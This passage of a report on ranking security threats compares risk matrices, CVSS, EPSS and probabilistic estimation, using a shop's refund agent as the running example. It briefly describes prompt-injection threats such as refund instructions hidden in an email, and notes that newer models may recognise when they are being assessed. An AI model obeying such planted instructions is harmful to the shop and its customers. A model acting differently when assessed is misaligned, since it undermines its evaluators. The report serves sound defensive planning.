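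The AIVSS results in *Beyond the Mandate* are good evidence that trained raters with clear instructions would usually agree on whether one of these threats belongs in the High or Medium band. They don't show whether the raters would agree on which of the eight High threats should come first. The researchers calculated a score from each rater's answers, so they could work out tau from the ratings they already have.

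## Checking whether the ranking is right

Even if the shop's two employees had ranked the threats in the same order, both could still be wrong, either because the form combines their ratings badly or because the ratings don't match the attacks and accidents that later happen. Anyone can check the arithmetic using the form alone, but checking the ratings requires records of real events, which are much easier to find for ordinary software flaws than for AI.

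### Errors in the arithmetic

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices, the family of forms that includes the shop's likelihood-impact grid. He showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. For example, take a grid with five equal bands for probability and five equal bands for losses of up to $1 million:

| | Probability | Loss | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
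|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat X | 0.39 | $390,000 | 2 × 2 | 4 | $152,100 |
| Threat Y | 0.81 | $10,000 | 5 × 1 | 5 | $8,100 |

Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss. Threat Y gets the higher score, although its expected loss is about a nineteenth of threat X's. The bands cause this error because threat X is near the top of both its bands, while threat Y only just reaches the highest probability band and is near the bottom of the lowest loss band, which covers everything up to $200,000. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

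*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably deserve the top frequency rating, but raters judge severity by the single spill, so they rate the first leak Medium and the second High. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second. An employee who rated threat D, the hidden refund instructions, by the cost of one $200 refund could make the same mistake.

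The errors are worst when the severe threats are rare and the frequent ones are mild. This is a common pattern, according to Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. They describe a two-by-two grid that Cox used to show the problem. Let the grid split probability at 0.5 and loss at $500,000, and suppose that each threat's probability and its loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75:

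- A threat with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of $350,000 is low on both scales, so it is Low. Its expected loss is $140,000.
- A threat with a probability of 0.7 and a loss of $50,000 is high on one scale, so it is Medium. Its expected loss is $35,000.

With these numbers, every Medium threat has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so a team would do better to choose between them at random. In the shop's own ratings, impact and likelihood also tend to move in opposite directions. Threat B, in which one customer sees another's records, has the highest impact and the lowest likelihood, and threat C, the flood of long requests, is nearly the reverse.

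The order can also depend on which numbers the form's designer attached to the ratings. Krisper lists several sets in use, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. With the first set, the shop's order was D, E, B, A, C. With the second, D scores 64, E and B tie at 32, and A and C tie at 16, even though the threats' ratings are the same.

### Separating the largest risks from the smallest

A defender of the grid can argue that it only needs to separate the largest risks from the smallest, not order every pair correctly. Cox made this a formal requirement, which he called weak consistency. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the mathematics, defines it as every threat in the top band having a higher quantitative risk than every threat in the bottom band. A top-band cell therefore can't share an edge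 with a bottom-band cell or lie in the lowest row or column.

The shop's grid passes this test if its scales have equal bands like those in the first example. Scores of 15 or more are High, and the smallest expected loss that can be rated High is 0.4 × $800,000 = $320,000. Scores below 8 are Low, and the largest expected loss that can be rated Low is 0.4 × $600,000 = $240,000. Threats X and Y are both Low, so staff who look only at the ratings avoid the error in their order. Medium is less informative because it runs from $120,000 to $480,000 and overlaps both other ratings.

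The defence therefore works for this grid, but designers often choose the bands badly. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of the papers it covered, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

Weak consistency also rules out writing High in every cell of the highest-impact row to guard against rare catastrophes. A 1% chance of losing $900,000 has an expected loss of $9,000. But if losing $900,000 would close the shop, the owner has good reason to fear that 1% chance more than a certain loss of $9,000. Cox's test assumes that a team wants to rank by expected loss, so a team should decide whether it does before using the test to judge a grid.

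Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's worry on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81, where −1 is the strongest possible), which was the situation Cox worried about. The matrix still put the real infections in the right bands, in that those rated Medium had larger calculated risks than those rated Low. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards to fill gaps in the data. However, risks within the Low band alone varied by a factor of a thousand. The test was also partly circular, because the researchers used their own severity judgements both to place each infection in the matrix and to calculate its risk.

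They advise people to use a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them. Even that requires people to read the matrix correctly. The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre reports in *The Risk Matrix* that members of the public in its study answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly using a matrix redesigned to make comparisons easier.

### CVSS scores and the flaws attackers used

Cox noted in 2008 that little research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which proposes a better way to issue public hazard warnings, still lists the lack of objective checks as a problem. Researchers have done more of this checking for software flaws, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

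The obvious alternative to CVSS is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST developed with academic researchers. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. The developers of EPSS trained a statistical model on records of past attacks, using information such as each flaw's description and age and reports from security companies. They publish new estimates every day.

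Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two on flaws published between March 2025 and March 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and left out any flaw already on CISA's list. They then assumed a team had time to examine only the top 5%, and counted how many of the flaws added to the list in the next 180 days were in that 5%. The last row below shows the average result of choosing at random.

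| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to rank | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws the team can examine | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the CVSS top 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, in the EPSS top 5% | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in a random 5% | 2 | 0.6 |

In the 2025 group, CVSS did better than chance and EPSS did much better than CVSS. The 2026 result is too close to call because that group had only 11 exploited flaws. In both groups, more than half of the exploited flaws were outside the top 5% on both CVSS and EPSS.

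Ties in CVSS scores also left most of the selection undecided. In the 2025 group, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, so the other 1,678 places had to be filled from the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose those published earliest. Other choices could have caught from 3 to 9 exploited flaws in total, still well short of 16. In the 2026 group the range was 1 to 5, so how the team broke ties could decide whether CVSS or EPSS came out ahead.

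A flaw's ranking can depend heavily on who scored it. A week after publication, one of the flaws, CVE-2025-68613, had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and was in both top 5% lists. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had scored it 8.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules gave that score priority, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Meanwhile, its EPSS estimate rose from 0.035 to 0.638, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited less than two months later.

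Attackers use so few flaws that an EPSS estimate far below 0.5 can still be among the highest. CVE-2025-68613, for example, was in the top 5% with an estimate of 0.035. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 flaws on CISA's list and found that only 19.9% had reached an estimate of 0.5 in any monthly record before CISA listed them. That figure shows how rarely EPSS gave a high probability in advance, but it doesn't measure how well EPSS ranked the flaws. Another 22.4% had no estimate at all before they were listed, which is a real limitation.

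CVSS has the opposite problem. The same study examined 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Of the 13 known to be exploited, 12 had CVSS scores of about 7 or more, but so did more than half of all 600. A team that fixed every flaw scoring 7 or more would have fixed nearly all the exploited ones, but these would have made up less than 4% of its fixes.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) calls these two measures coverage (recall) and efficiency (precision), and says published research has found EPSS better than CVSS on both. Even a good predictor has trouble finding a few dozen flaws among tens of thousands. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), the 2021 version of EPSS scored 0.838 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that a randomly chosen exploited flaw had about an 84% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen unexploited one. At that accuracy,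 an exploited flaw in the 2025 group would rank, on average, below 16% of the unexploited ones. That is about 6,200 flaws, over three times as many as the team could examine.

The tests have three main limits:

- **They depend on an incomplete list.** *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws on CISA's list and 4,599 on a private company's. Empirical Security's *introducing epss version 4*, from a company that helped create EPSS, refers to evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. Some of the flaws that count as unexploited in these tests were probably exploited.
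- **They are slightly out of date.** Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS. Version 5 came out in June 2026, and in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* the company reports a 23% improvement.
- **They cover only half of the question.** Exploitation concerns likelihood, whereas CVSS Base scores were meant to describe severity. A flaw that attackers used once to deface a web page counts the same here as one that shut down a hospital.

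EPSS gives little direct help with the shop's five threats because it covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue, which has no entries for the shop's agent. The staff could use EPSS for the ordinary software that the agent runs on.

### Outcome data for AI threats

EPSS is possible because thousands of organisations run the same flawed software and many of them record attacks on it. AI agents are less uniform. An email that fools one shop's agent may fail against another shop's agent with a different model, prompt or refund limit, so a record of the first attack is less useful for estimating the second shop's risk.

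*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this kind of evidence. The experts worried about biased reporting in AI incident databases. Many entries record that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used. Catalogues of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test the impact half of a ranking.

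Because of gaps like these, OWASP's incident records can't settle whether practitioners were right to vote prompt injection the top risk in its 2026 list.

Data on attack success is easier to collect. The 2026 *STRIDE-AI* offers no independent check, though, because it seems to base a score on the success rate. In a fair test, raters would score a set of threats before anyone attacks the system. Testers who hadn't seen the scores would then try each attack many times. The last step would be to compare the ranking by score with the ranking by success rate, for instance with Kendall's tau.

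The shop could do this on a small scale for threats A (a stranger posing as a customer), C and D. It would learn how often an attack works once somebody tries it, but not how many people will try next year or how much a leaked address would harm the customer who lives there.

### Fifty-six attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no outcome data either, so they asked instead whether the older schemes can distinguish between attacks on language models. They took eight published attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Three AI systems available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every attack with DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. The researchers averaged the ratings for each question and checked the systems' reasoning.

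Many of the questions got nearly the same answer for every attack. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Under SSVC, 53 had a published demonstration but no known use by attackers. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes are inadequate for such attacks. They are right that some questions contribute little, because a question with the same rating for every risk cannot affect how the risks are ordered, as Krisper points out.

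The final scores varied more than this suggests. The eight prompt-injection attacks had CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3, or Medium to Critical. Under SSVC, seven of them needed immediate action and the eighth could wait indefinitely. A few questions with varied answers can separate threats even if the answers to the other questions are mostly the same.

The method also affected how much variation there was to find:

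- **Averaging narrows the spread.** Ratings of 4, 7 and 10 become a 7, and so do three ratings of 7.
- **The researchers sometimes widened it.** When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, they asked it for distinct ones, and it changed three ratings.
- **Their measure of spread depends on the average.** For DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, they divided the standard deviation by the mean. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 vary by 10% on this measure, while ratings of 1, 2 and 3 vary by 41%, although the gaps are the same.

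It is also unclear how well the three systems could rate an unfamiliar attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tried the method on nine older software flaws that people had already scored. The averaged answers matched every CVSS answer for seven of the nine flaws, but every SSVC answer for only one. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The systems may also have seen the CVSS scores during training, since these had been public for years. If so, the close CVSS match is weak evidence of how well they would rate new attacks. Today's models might do better, but checking this would require testing them on flaws published after their training.

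A more basic problem is that a scheme can produce varied scores without ranking the attacks correctly. Random scores would also vary, and similar scores would be correct if the 56 attacks really were about equally dangerous. A team can use the study to justify dropping columns that never vary, but not to tell whether any of the four schemes puts the attacks in the right order. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future schemes should include measured success rates, which would at least tie the scores to evidence from outside the form.

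### Estimating probabilities and losses

Krisper would abandon ratings and have people estimate real quantities, such as the number of attacks in a year and the cost of each in dollars. They would give each estimate as a range, often one they are 90% sure contains the true figure. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total loss and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how likely the organisation is to lose more than any given amount.

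Here are invented estimates for two of the shop's threats over the next year:

- **Threat D, hidden refund instructions:** between 5 and 200 false refunds of $200 each, for a loss of $1,000 to $40,000.
- **Threat B, one customer's records shown to another:** a 10% chance of a serious leak, which would cost between $2,000 and $200,000.

If each range describes a log-normal curve, a common choice for losses that are usually modest but occasionally very large, the results are:

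| | Threat D | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $11,900 | $5,300 |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 34% | 7% |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Threat D costs more on average, but threat B is about twice as likely to cause a loss above $100,000. An owner who could absorb a bad month but not a lawsuit might reasonably fix B first, an option they would not have seen with only one score per threat.

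The staff can also see that the chance of a serious leak is the estimate that matters most. If it were above about 22%, threat B would have the higher expected loss too, so it would be worth spending a day finding out how often the agent mixes up customers. The figures are still based on guesses, and a result of $11,900 can look more certain than it is. But the staff can check a guess of 5 to 200 false refunds against the actual number, which they can't do with a rating of 4.

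In 2025, Murray and colleagues published a method for applying this approach to advanced AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, modellers choose a few representative scenarios and break each into steps. Starting from historical data on attacks without AI, they estimate how often attackers would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow. Experts then judge how far an AI model's results on standard tests should change those estimates, and a simulation combines the estimates into a range for the yearly damage. In a companion study, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, using the steps in MITRE ATT&CK.

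These models concern people who misuse AI to attack others, so they don't directly rank threats to a shop's agent. But most current models treat their estimates as independent, which would be a problem for the shop too. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If half of attackers have an AI model good enough for every step and the other half can't manage any, it succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues think the second pattern is closer to the truth for AI, since an AI model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. But modelling the connections between estimates is laborious, because five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

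Attackers' choices also cause difficulty. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they act. So although Cox criticises matrices, he does not endorse the numerical alternative in every case.

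### Checking the experts' estimates

Estimates are fairly easy to check when the same people make many of them about everyday quantities. If an employee gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the true figures should fall inside. If only 10 do, the employee is overconfident and should give wider ranges. Krisper cites the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard's recommendation that people get this feedback regularly and quickly. The shop could start with figures it will know within a month, such as the number of disputed refunds.

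Nobody can check an estimate of a catastrophe this way, since the point of making it is to prevent the event. Jackson and colleagues list several partial checks:

- **Vary the inputs.** If a large change in one estimate barely affects the result, an error in it matters less. If small changes reverse the conclusion, nobody should rely on a single figure.
- **Test one step.** In a controlled experiment, some novices attempt part of an attack with an AI model's help and others without it. The difference can confirm or contradict the experts' estimate for that step.
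- **Record the assumptions.** Each estimate should come with its evidence, so that someone can revise it when a more capable model or a new kind of attack appears.
- **Build several models.** Two models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which defence would reduce it most, which may be all that a decision requires.

The last check can mislead if the models share an assumption. For example, two models that treat the five steps as independent could produce the same wrong order.

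The workshop's experts also disagreed about who should make the estimates. People who know both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce. Skilled general forecasters may partly replace them, but it is unclear whether they can judge a highly technical step. Language models told to answer as experts are cheap to use, and some recent work has found that their estimates correlate highly with human ones.

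Correlation is a weak test, because a model whose estimates were all ten times too high would still correlate perfectly with the truth. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other, so matching one group proves little. Jackson and colleagues say it is circular to ask language models to estimate the dangers of language models, especially as newer ones may recognise that they are being assessed.

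## Choosing a method and acting on the ranking

The right mix of methods for finding and ranking threats depends on the team's time and skill, the number of systems it looks after and who will use the results.

### The methods side by side

Beyer compares nine established methods on ten dimensions. One dimension is the method's point of view, such as the attacker's or the organisation's. On the other nine, Beyer rates each method's support as full, partial or absent. Only four of the 81 ratings are full, three for ranking and one, OCTAVE's, for human error. The low ratings matter less for a small organisation, because Beyer chose the dimensions to expose gaps in organisations that depend on cloud services, contractors and outside suppliers.

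The dimension labelled "AI" covers whether a method has rules for working with an AI assistant, not whether a team can use the method to find threats to an AI system. None of the nine methods has such rules.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI-specific methods on a small firm's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with the previous edition of OWASP's language-model list, nine entries of which applied to the system. A method based on STRIDE covered three entries and missed prompt injection, even though outsiders' emails go straight to the model. The other two methods covered four. None of the three covered supply chain, excessive agency, improper output handling, leaked system prompts or misinformation. This was only one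 system, but the result suggests that a team should read the OWASP list even if its method is designed for AI.

Fewer figures are available on how long threat modelling takes. The four teams that Tuma and colleagues observed took four to seven hours to diagram a car-industry system, analyse it and set priorities. In *Fast, Cheap and Good*, Shostack (2021) allows minutes for just asking "What can go wrong?" and an hour for a session of Elevation of Privilege, a card game with 84 hints based on STRIDE.

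| Method | What it finds | Does it rank? | Skill and time | AI-specific threats | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "What can go wrong?" | Whatever comes to mind | No | None; minutes | Only those people already know | None, unless someone takes notes |
| STRIDE | Threats to each part of a diagram | No | Some training; hours | Weak without an AI list beside it | A diagram and a list of threats |
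| Attack trees | Ways to reach one known goal | Only the routes to that goal | Security knowledge; longer for bigger trees | Good if the analyst knows the attacks | A tree with estimates |
| PASTA | Threats to business aims | Yes, in its last stage | Experts; slow | Depends on the threat lists used | Documents from seven stages |
| MAESTRO | Threats within and between layers of an agent system | No | Knowledge of agents | Strong | A list of threats by layer |
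| OWASP's AI lists | Common known threats | For the industry, not for one system | Little; quick to read | Strong, but weak on ordinary fraud | None |
| Likelihood-impact grid | Nothing new | Yes | Little; about a minute per threat | Depends on the wording of the scales | Two ratings, and reasons if the form asks |
| AIVSS | Nothing new | Yes, though scores bunch near the top | Knowledge of CVSS; 23 answers per threat | Ten factors for agents | The answers and a score |
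| Threat card | Nothing new | By judgement | Little; a few minutes per threat | Depends on the writer | A short reason that anyone can read |

The minute-per-threat figure comes from Tuma and colleagues' study, in which one STRIDE team prioritised 27 threats in 20 minutes and the other prioritised 52 in 50 minutes. In a survey reported in *AsIf* (2024), 12 industry experts rated prioritisation among the least complex steps of threat modelling, while nine of them found it challenging to identify ways to attack a system.

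Quick rankings can be inaccurate, though. At the organisation whose staff had security experience, 73% of the STRIDE team's priorities matched the researchers'. At the other, whose staff were novices, only 32% matched, and the researchers lowered half of the team's priorities. But the novices listed about twice as many correct threats per hour as the experienced teams. A small organisation that can afford only a little of an expert's time might therefore do best to find the threats itself and ask the expert to check the list and its order.

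### Three combinations

**A small team with one chatbot**, such as the shop's, can draw a data flow diagram, apply STRIDE to each part, check the result against OWASP's two lists and rank the threats on a grid or on cards. If time is short, the staff should write shorter notes rather than skip any pairing of a part with a STRIDE category. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that free-form brainstorming isn't STRIDE, because matching parts to categories is what makes STRIDE systematic. AIVSS would add little, since a team that rates its only agent once gets the same ranking as with CVSS.

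The staff should also enter each threat in the system they use to assign work. Seven developers at the small firm in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study asked for templates, a short training session and a link to their ticketing system. They had read a report about the methods but had not used them, so these were first impressions. Still, the requests are easy to meet.

**A company with many agents** has to compare threats from different teams and look for threats that arise between agents. It could use MAESTRO for each agent system and STRIDE per interaction wherever agents exchange data. OWASP recommends MAESTRO alongside AIVSS, whose ten agent factors have some use here because they differ between agents. Many scores will still be Critical, so the company also needs an SSVC-style decision tree or a bug bar to decide what each team should do.

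Such a company should also ask one of Beyer's questions, whether parties that look independent really are. If one agent proposes refunds and a second approves them, but both run on the same model, the same hidden instruction might fool both. The second check would then add much less protection than it seems to.

A company this size may also want a language model to write first drafts of its threat models. *Auspex* (2025) describes an assistant that produces them in minutes, and Shostack's *Appsec roundup* (2026) points to an account of how the travel company TUI supports more than 100 teams with AI. Beyer would let a model suggest threats and attack-tree branches but leave final severity ratings to people. That seems sensible, because there is little evidence that models rank threats correctly.

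A model developer can't draw a diagram of every product that will use its model, so it needs to start from scenarios of harm and choose them carefully. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* notes that much academic work has been about model theft, which worries the companies that make models but may be less important than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting.

After choosing scenarios, the developer can design tests for them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends working in this order and revising both later. In its running example, about attacks on critical infrastructure, the people who will use the results care only about attacks by software developers employed at the sites, so testers can leave out scenarios with other attackers. For the worst scenarios, estimating ranges of probability and loss is worth the extra work.

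The developer also has ordinary systems to protect, including its training and testing machines. STRIDE suits these, provided someone checks the diagram against the real machines. For threats to training, Shostack + Friends Blog suggests a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute, and describes MITRE ATLAS as more useful to organisations that run or call a finished model.

### When to rank

Practitioners disagree about whether a team should think about priority while it is still looking for threats. Shostack warns that people may rank whatever comes to mind first, or stop searching once they have a few serious threats or enough to use up the repair budget. They may also dismiss a threat because they misjudged its likelihood or impact, and never come back to it. He would finish answering "What can go wrong?" first, and rank threats only when answering "What are we going to do about it?"

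This could easily happen at the shop. The staff would probably think of false refunds first, since refunds involve money and an obvious attacker. If they stopped there, they would not write down threat B, in which one customer sees another's records. Threat B needs no attacker, and it has the highest impact rating of the five.

In *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011), Shostack goes further and suggests that a team should record each threat as a bug and leave the ranking to the meeting where developers decide which bugs to fix. Wendy Nather had argued that a team should also consider probability during design, before anyone has written the bugs. Shostack replied that developers would rank the bugs again anyway, and he worried that security experts who had already assessed the risks would skip the later meeting. This is a good reason for a large company to rank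 late, but it matters less at the shop, where the same two or three people would attend both meetings.

Ranking early helps because analysts have limited time and threat lists grow long. *Towards security threats that matter* argues that analysts spend a lot of time finding threats that they later rank lowest and ignore, even though security experts are scarce. Users of eSTRIDE avoid some of this work by ranking assets first and skipping the STRIDE categories that don't affect the properties that matter for valuable assets.

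Tuma and colleagues' comparison of the two methods gives some evidence on whether early ranking hides important threats. These are the high-priority threats that each team found:

| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both | Different threats in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced organisation | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Novice organisation | 6 | 15 | 4 | 17 |

Of the 25 different high-priority threats, the eSTRIDE teams found 23 and the STRIDE teams found 10. Ranking assets first therefore led the eSTRIDE teams to miss two high-priority threats that the STRIDE teams found. The eSTRIDE teams also missed more of the medium- and low-priority threats, which the method is designed to allow.

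The result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers, some of whom had invented eSTRIDE, judged which threats were high-priority, although they discussed the less clear cases with the organisations. At the experienced organisation, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and took 80 minutes longer. The count also leaves out any threat that both teams missed.

Still, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Shostack mainly warns against ranking threats during the search, whereas the eSTRIDE teams ranked assets before it. He also objects to that approach in *Fast, Cheap and Good*, where he says that methods centred on a core asset tend to lose sight of auxiliary systems. If the shop decided that money was its only important asset and skipped information disclosure, it would miss threat B again.

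The shop can get most of the benefit of both approaches. The staff could rank their assets to decide where to start, but still go through all 52 pairs and give each threat a line before ranking the threats. They could then do the slower work only for the top few, as Beyer does with attack trees. A company with thousands of pairs will have to skip some, and should write down which ones and why, so someone can return to them.

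### A procedure for using scores

1. **Anchor each scale with examples.** Write a case from the team's own system beside each number. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues* does this for its bug bar: "Important", for instance, includes threats that make a system unusable with no known workaround. The evidence is indirect. Raters with written definitions have agreed better than raters without them, but those studies differed in other ways too.
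2. **Have at least two people rate independently.** This step has the best evidence behind it, because the survey of CVSS users found so much disagreement. At least one rater should have security experience.
3. **Discuss the gaps.** This is mainly practitioners' advice. Start with the widest gaps and ask what each person imagined happening. Keep the discussion short, because Tuma and colleagues found that arguments about whether an attack was feasible could bring a team to a halt. At their most focused, the experienced teams analysed a threat thoroughly in about five minutes.
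4. **Record the reasons.** NIST and Beyer both advise this, and there is some evidence for it. One STRIDE team in Tuma and colleagues' study reported 27 threats, and the researchers couldn't assess 13 of them because the entries left out too much. Beyer adds a useful rule: link each claim to its source or label it an assumption.
5. **Set the cost of the fix beside the severity.** This rests on practitioners' advice and common sense. Keep the two in separate columns. Dividing a score by the days of work would treat a 16 as exactly twice as bad as an 8, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify.
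6. **Treat near-ties as ties.** This follows from the arithmetic and from how often raters disagree. On the shop's grid, raising one rating by a point adds between 1 and 5 points to the score, so a gap of two points means little.
7. **Score again when the model, tools or permissions change.** This too is practitioners' advice. AWS's *SEC01-BP07 Identify threats and prioritize mitigations using a threat model* recommends revisiting the work after a major change, a new feature or a change in the threats. Read the old reasons before entering new numbers, because people's ratings can drift even when nothing about the system has changed.

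If the shop raised the refund limit from $200 to $500, for example, the staff would need to reconsider threats A and D. If the provider replaced the model, they would need to test D again, because the new model might follow hidden instructions more or less often.

The fifth step can change the order of work a good deal. Suppose the staff make these estimates:

| Threat | Score | Possible fix | Effort |
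|---|---|---|---|
| D. Instructions hidden in an email trigger a refund | 16 | The refund service stops at $1,000 a day until an employee has checked | 1 day |
| E. False text is planted in the help documents | 12 | An employee checks the telephone numbers in each new manual | 1 hour a month |
| B. One customer's records are shown to another | 10 | The agent program fetches only orders placed from the sender's email address | 2 days |
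| A. Someone poses as a customer | 9 | The same fix as for B, since the stranger writes from a new address | None extra |
| C. A flood of long requests runs up cost | 8 | The model provider caps the monthly bill | 1 hour |

The scores don't account for how long a fix takes or whether it also helps with another threat. Threat C has the lowest score, but the staff should probably address it first because the fix takes only an hour. The fix for B also stops most cases of A, though not those where the stranger forges the customer's address.

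Microsoft calls for an explicit response to every threat, including unlikely ones. Frequent failures need automatic controls, such as the cap for threat C. A team may rely on people to step in for rare but severe failures, so for threat B the shop could also decide in advance who will stop the agent and tell the customer whose address leaked.

### A sensitivity test

Before acting on the ranking, the staff should check whether a small error in the ratings would change it. Suppose the logs suggest that the agent mixes up customers more often than the staff expected, and tests suggest that hidden instructions work less often. Threat B's likelihood might then be 3 instead of 2, and threat D's might be 3 instead of 4. The impact ratings stay at 5 for B and 4 for D.

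| Threat | Original score | Only B changes | Only D changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 16 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| E | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **First place** | **D** | **D** | **D and E** | **B** |

Together, the two changes move B from third place to first, with a score of 15 against 12 for D and E. They also change B's rating to High and D's to Medium. If the shop had a rule to fix every High threat this month, it would now fix B and leave D, the reverse of its original plan.

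The staff can test the other ratings in the same way. The grid has ten ratings, and each can move up or down by one point, except B's impact, which is already 5. None of these 19 possible changes alone puts another threat above D, although three produce a tie between D and E. Two small mistakes together, however, could move D out of first place.

Threat B has the least certain score, because changing its likelihood by one point would move the score down to 5 or up to 15, a wider range than for any other threat. The staff should therefore spend their next spare day testing B, perhaps by sending a test copy of the agent a few hundred emails from invented customers with similar names. If the answer is still unclear, they could fix both B and D without settling the order, which they estimate would take three days.

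### Signs of a failing worksheet

People sometimes adjust ratings to avoid work. Bongiorno (2001), in *Use FMEAs to improve your product development process*, describes this in manufacturing teams that use FMEA. Any score above a cut-off required action from the people doing the rating, so teams that rated honestly ended up with more work than teams that lowered their scores. Meetings often turned into bargaining over how to get below the cut-off.

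Bongiorno recommends standard scales, a firm facilitator, and action on the ten highest items instead of everything above a cut-off. A team could still bargain to keep an item out of the top ten, but it would have to argue that some other item was worse. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, a 2019 car industry handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives each combination of ratings a High, Medium or Low priority for action.

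The shop could have the same problem. If it only has to fix threats that score 15 or more, a rater could avoid a day's work by lowering D's likelihood from 4 to 3. An honest rater might make the same change after a good test result, so the owner needs to check the recorded reason as well as the score.

Other signs are easier to spot:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores fall in one band | The examples are too vague, or the formula pushes scores together | Rewrite the examples, or compare the threats in pairs |
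| Scores fall although nobody has changed the system | The team is reducing numbers instead of risk | Ask what new evidence justified each change |
| Nobody has added a threat since the first meeting | The search ended too early | Go through the diagram again with a different list |
| The reasons are blank or nearly identical | Raters are filling in a form, not thinking about each threat | Rate fewer threats, with a sentence for each |
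| Staff fix things in some other order | The ranking leaves out cost or something else they care about | Ask them what it is and add a column |
| Incidents come from threats that are missing or ranked low | The list or the ratings are wrong | Correct the row, then look for similar mistakes |

The last sign is the most serious, but the absence of an incident is hard to interpret. If threat D never causes one, the staff may have overrated it, or their fix may have worked. Shostack + Friends Blog raises this difficulty about evaluating any ranking. An incident involving a threat near the bottom of the list is clearer evidence that something went wrong, though even a correct ranking will sometimes be followed by one.
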